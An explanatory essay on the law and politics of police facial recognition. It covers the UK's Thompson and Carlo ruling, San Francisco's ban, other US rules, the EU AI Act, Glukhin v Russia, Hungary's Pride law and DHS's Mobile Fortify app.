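Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. On February 23, 2024, police stopped him near London Bridge after facial recognition software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents, the South East Londoner reported.

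Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy. The High Court ruled against them on April 21, 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The court considered only the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, nearly seven months after Thompson's stop, so it did not decide whether officers had treated him lawfully.

The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations:

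- at crime hotspots, and at hotspots for missing persons;
- in protective security operations, including at major events and critical national infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence indicates that someone police are looking for is likely to be at a particular place.

The main dispute was over crime hotspots, which the Met identifies from crime data, intelligence and "operational experience". Thompson and Carlo argued that the last term was too vague and that the policy let police put cameras across large parts of London, especially in crowded places. The judges read "operational experience" as the experience of the force as a whole, applied within set criteria, not an officer's hunch. They also noted that the number of people passing through an area is not one of the criteria, so some quiet places qualify as hotspots while many busy ones do not.

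In *Bridges*, the police had no clear criteria for choosing who to put on a watchlist or where to place cameras. The Met's policy has both, and also requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment before every deployment. That assessment must consider whether the cameras might discourage people from protesting. The judges therefore found that the policy met the test that South Wales Police had failed. They also rejected the argument that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*.

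The judgment shows that this legal test does little to limit the scale of surveillance. A policy can clearly define where officers may use cameras and still allow a great many locations. The judges held that even a broad power can be lawful, as long as clear rules and safeguards constrain how police use it. For the same reason, they refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover.

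The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate or whether the Met had complied with the equality duty. They raised concerns about discrimination, but the judges were not persuaded that these made the policy unlawful. The judges therefore did not weigh the total benefit of live facial recognition against its effect on everyone scanned. The judges in *Bridges* had not done so either, though they had suggested that a challenge to a general policy might be the place to do it. The Court of Appeal is not bound by the High Court's ruling and could disagree with it in a future appeal.

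### The rules now being written

The government accepts that the existing rules are a patchwork. It consulted on a new legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on November 4, 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute covering the police and other public bodies, and a single oversight body to take over and expand the work of existing regulators. The government also plans a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for private companies, including shops.

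The new regulator could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, though the Home Office expects this only "in extreme cases". By contrast, at the time of *Bridges*, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner could advise police on the government's code but could not enforce it. Police would also have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias.

The proposed limit on where cameras can go is looser than one the *Bridges* judges mentioned, under which police would need reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be present. In its announcement, the Home Office says police would use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which could be true almost anywhere in a city the size of London. It is also unclear how a law about "wanted people" would apply to sex offenders who are not wanted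 for anything, although the Home Office praises the stops of such offenders at Carnival in the same announcement.

Parliament has yet to pass the "stronger laws" promised in the announcement's title. On November 17, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) and noted that the government had not yet laid its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, and whether the regulator would have enough money. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on November 25 (*New inquiry*, 2026).

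Meanwhile, police are expanding their use of facial recognition. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. The Met plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, and critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accuse the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. The cameras on Oxford Street are due in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

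In November, the Met also began a trial of operator-initiated facial recognition, in which 100 officers can use their phones to identify people on the spot. The campaign group Privacy International (2026) reports that the trial will last six months. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that officers can scan people's faces without their consent. Both *Bridges* and *Thompson and Carlo* were about live cameras, where the main safeguard was rules on whom police could look for and where. With a phone, an officer chooses whose face to scan, so the new law will need to limit that choice as well.

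## San Francisco's ban, later limits, and use against protesters and migrants

British courts have let police scan crowds as long as clear rules limit how they do it, but San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition at all. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 1 on May 14, 2019, for the first such ban in an American city. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the one opponent, former prosecutor Catherine Stefani, worried about "politicizing these decisions".

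### The San Francisco ordinance

The ban was part of a wider surveillance law. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a city department that wants other surveillance technology must submit an impact report and get the supervisors to approve a policy for using it, but a department cannot get this approval for facial recognition.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2019) found in its ordinance that facial recognition's danger to civil rights substantially outweighs its claimed benefits, and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. The ordinance's sponsor, Aaron Peskin, said, "We can have good policing without being a police state." Accuracy was therefore only part of the case for the ban, and more accurate software would not resolve the objection to monitoring.

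Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the ordinance to the case of Denise Green, a bus driver. According to Mission Local (2024), an automatic licence plate reader misread her plate in 2009, and officers held her at gunpoint without checking the number themselves. Police in Detroit made similar mistakes with facial recognition.

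The ban covers both the software and the information it produces. It binds city departments, including the police, but not federal agencies, businesses or residents. It also has three main exceptions:

- A department may keep a facial recognition result that it did not ask for, if it logs the result in its annual surveillance report.
- It may own a device with built-in facial recognition that it cannot remove, such as a phone, if it does not use that function. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors revised the rules in December 2019, after the original wording had caught ordinary phones.
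- The ban is subject to clauses that protect the legal powers of the district attorney and the sheriff.

The first exception implies that officers may not ask another agency to run a search for them. But The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman told the paper that the requests broke the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, had obtained at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

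SFist (2024) suggested that San Francisco had a "sham ban". That is too harsh if the count of five searches in five years is roughly right, since that is very few for a large city. But five is a minimum, and reporters had to go through police documents to find them.

### What Proposition E changed

In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, a police measure backed by Mayor London Breed, with 54% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E* (2024). The measure lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board of Supervisors. They may then keep using it unless the supervisors pass an ordinance rejecting the policy. Police have already tested electronic location trackers this way.

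Proposition E also exempts police cameras and drones from the surveillance chapter of the city's code, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption permits facial recognition. The City Attorney's Office told voters that the measure would let police install cameras "with facial recognition technology". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the 2019 ban would still apply.

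The wording partly supports both readings. The ban applies "notwithstanding" anything else in its chapter, which clearly keeps facial recognition out of the one-year trials. But the exemption for cameras removes them from the whole chapter, including the ban. It also appears in a separate chapter, the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*, to which "notwithstanding" does not apply. The City Attorney's reading therefore seems stronger for cameras. Neither reading is evidence that police have installed such cameras, and 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025) still described the technology as banned.

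San Francisco may also start auditing its surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, under a bill described in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026). Four of the eleven supervisors voted against the bill in July 2026 (Mission Local, 2026). The provision would not change the ban, but with fewer audits a forbidden search could go unnoticed for longer.

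### Other American rules

Other cities and states have chosen different limits:

| Place | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Boston (2020) | City officials may not use facial recognition or ask others to use it for them |
| Portland, Oregon (2020) | Bans use by the city and, since 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public |
| New Orleans (2020, loosened 2022) | Police may request searches for suspects in violent crimes |
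| Virginia (2021, loosened 2022) | Police may search for listed purposes but may not track people live in public |
| Montana (2023) | Police generally need a warrant to search for a suspect in a serious crime |
| Maryland (2024) | Police may search only for listed crimes, need other evidence for an arrest, and may not identify people live |

Boston's ordinance addresses the workaround San Francisco's officers used. Police may use evidence from another agency's facial recognition search only if nobody in the city's government asked for the search. Portland went further than either city by covering shops and other businesses, which can otherwise run their own watchlists and call the police.

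Virginia effectively banned local police from using facial recognition by requiring specific permission from the state legislature, but replaced that rule a year later. Its current law requires software that finds at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test. That threshold limits false negatives, while NIST's tests found larger demographic differences in false positives. The law also requires "minimal" variation between demographic groups, which could cover false positives, but it does not define "minimal."

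New Orleans shows that a written limit can matter little if nobody checks compliance. The city's 2022 ordinance allowed searches for particular suspects. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that, since early 2023, police had been receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras. When a camera matched a passer-by to the group's watchlist, an app sent an alert to officers' phones. The alerts played a part in at least 34 arrests. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused them in April while her department checked whether they complied with the ordinance. In May, Project NOLA's cameras helped police find a man who had escaped from the city's jail, and in June the council debated an ordinance to permit live alerts.

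### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act (2024) falls between a ban and the British approach. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, in places open to the public. The Act counts short delays as real time, so police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes to run the comparison.

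There are three exceptions, and each applies only where the use is strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, where the maximum sentence is at least four years.

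A member state must pass its own law permitting live use before its police can rely on the exceptions, and that law may be stricter than the exceptions. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

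London's deployments would be hard to fit within these limits. The Metropolitan Police approves its own operations, and its watchlists of more than 16,000 people include many not suspected of any of the 16 types of crime.

The Act regulates retrospective searches less strictly. It classes the software as high-risk, which imposes requirements for testing and record-keeping, but does not prohibit it. Police must seek approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours of a search for a suspect. They need no approval for an initial search to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to a crime, such as a CCTV still of a robbery. Every search must have some link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat or a missing person. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late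 as December 2027.

The distinction makes sense if the main harm is scanning everyone who passes. It does less to protect protesters, because police can film a march and search for the faces later.

### Glukhin and the Moscow metro

Supporters of bans fear that governments will turn tools bought to catch criminals against their critics. That happened to Nikolay Glukhin in Russia. On August 23, 2019, he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and identified him. A week later they arrested him in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration.

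In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. No police record stated that officers had used facial recognition, but Glukhin said an officer had told him about the cameras. The judges noted that Russia did not explicitly deny using the technology and offered no other explanation of how police had identified him so quickly. They inferred that police had used it. Requiring direct evidence would have made the case almost impossible to prove, since only the police knew how they had found him.

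The judges said that using live cameras to find Glukhin in the metro needed an even stronger justification than searching for his face in the Telegram pictures. They doubted that Russian law contained adequate safeguards, but based their decision on whether the measures were necessary. Glukhin had endangered nobody, and they found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. The court did not rule out all police use of facial recognition, and it accepted that modern technology is important in fighting crime.

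The ruling in Glukhin's case came almost four years after his arrest, when Russia was no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

### Hungary's Pride law

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned public gatherings that broke its restrictions on depicting homosexuality to children, a measure aimed at Pride marches. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Parliament also allowed police to identify attendees with facial recognition, which they could previously use only for crimes and the more serious petty offences.

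Police banned Budapest Pride that June, but the city's mayor declared it a municipal event and more than 100,000 people marched. In July police announced they would not take action against those who attended. Hungary had authorised police to use the software, but no publicly known case shows that they identified a marcher with it. The threat of identification may still have kept some people at home, though the turnout suggests that it did not deter most.

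Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian law violated the AI Act. But police there normally send still images to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. If that counts as a retrospective search, the Act's ban on live identification does not apply, and its weaker rules on retrospective searches were not yet in effect.

### Mobile Fortify

The use of facial recognition against migrants is well documented in the United States. Officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photograph people on the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app for operator-initiated facial recognition. The app searches government databases for the face and returns personal details, including whether the person has been ordered to leave the country. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported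 that these databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images and belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies.

A gallery of that size makes false matches harder to avoid. At Example A's rate of one false match per million comparisons, searching 1.2 billion images would produce about 1,200 false matches. A real system would use a much stricter threshold or search only part of the collection, so this figure does not predict how often the app is wrong.

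In at least one documented case, the app misidentified someone. During a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon, it returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The Oregon case contradicts that claim, and the instruction is dangerous because officers who follow it would disregard evidence that could expose a false match.

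Officers have also scanned American citizens and children. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) describes footage of Border Patrol agents using it on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026. According to Biometric Update, they allege that agents scan people before establishing a legal reason to detain them, give them no chance to refuse, and keep the images for 15 years whatever the outcome.

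The lawsuit has not stopped the scans. It mainly concerns whether DHS may send Border Patrol agents to a state without an international border, so even a victory might not settle the rules for facial recognition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) lists the case as ongoing. DHS asked the judge in March to dismiss it.

DHS has also used facial recognition on protesters. In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that the department had identified people at protests outside a detention centre in Newark, New Jersey, who had also been at protests in Oregon. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reported his statement. The administration denies having a database of protesters, but recognising the same people in both states requires some record of who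 attended the first protests.

Face scanning may spread to local police. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a DHS document, obtained by Cox, about a second app. It is for local officers in a programme that lets them enforce immigration law on ICE's behalf. About 1,300 police agencies take part. The app compares a face with more than 250 million records, including visa records, and either tells the officer not to detain the person or gives a code for getting more information from ICE. According to the document, the app launched in September 2025, but it is not clear how many officers use it.

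404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants* reported that CBP had released a similar app, Mobile Identify, to local police. By February 2026 the app was no longer in Google's app store, and Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, could not find out whether any police department was using it.

### Is there a slide toward repression?

Critics of facial recognition expect police to use it first for serious crimes and then for lesser ones. They also expect police to search larger collections of photographs, replace temporary cameras with permanent ones, and share the tools with other agencies, until a government can identify almost anyone in public, including its opponents.

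Each of these stages has happened somewhere. Hungary extended facial recognition to petty offences. DHS searches photographs that people provided to travel. London is moving from vans to fixed cameras. ICE has built an app for local police. A democratic government has already used the technology to identify protesters in Newark.

These examples come from different countries, and no single democracy has gone through the whole sequence, so they do not show that one stage leads to the next. Use has also narrowed in some places. In 2019 Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and the Williams settlement later barred arrests based on a match alone. Russia was prosecuting peaceful protesters before it had these cameras, so facial recognition made repression easier there but did not create it.

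Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed San Francisco's ban, called comparisons with China silly because Americans have strong constitutional protections. Laws and courts can stop abuses. A warrant requirement like Montana's is especially useful because a judge considers the search before it happens, while a lawsuit usually comes afterwards and depends on the person finding out about the search. But neither Montana's law nor San Francisco's ban binds federal immigration agents. Limiting those agents would take an act of Congress or a federal court ruling.

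Legal limits also offer little protection when the legislature itself wants to use the technology against protesters. A later legislature can also repeal a ban, as New Orleans did within two years, but the government would then have more of the system to build. Hungary already had the software and the photographs, so its parliament only had to change the list of offences.
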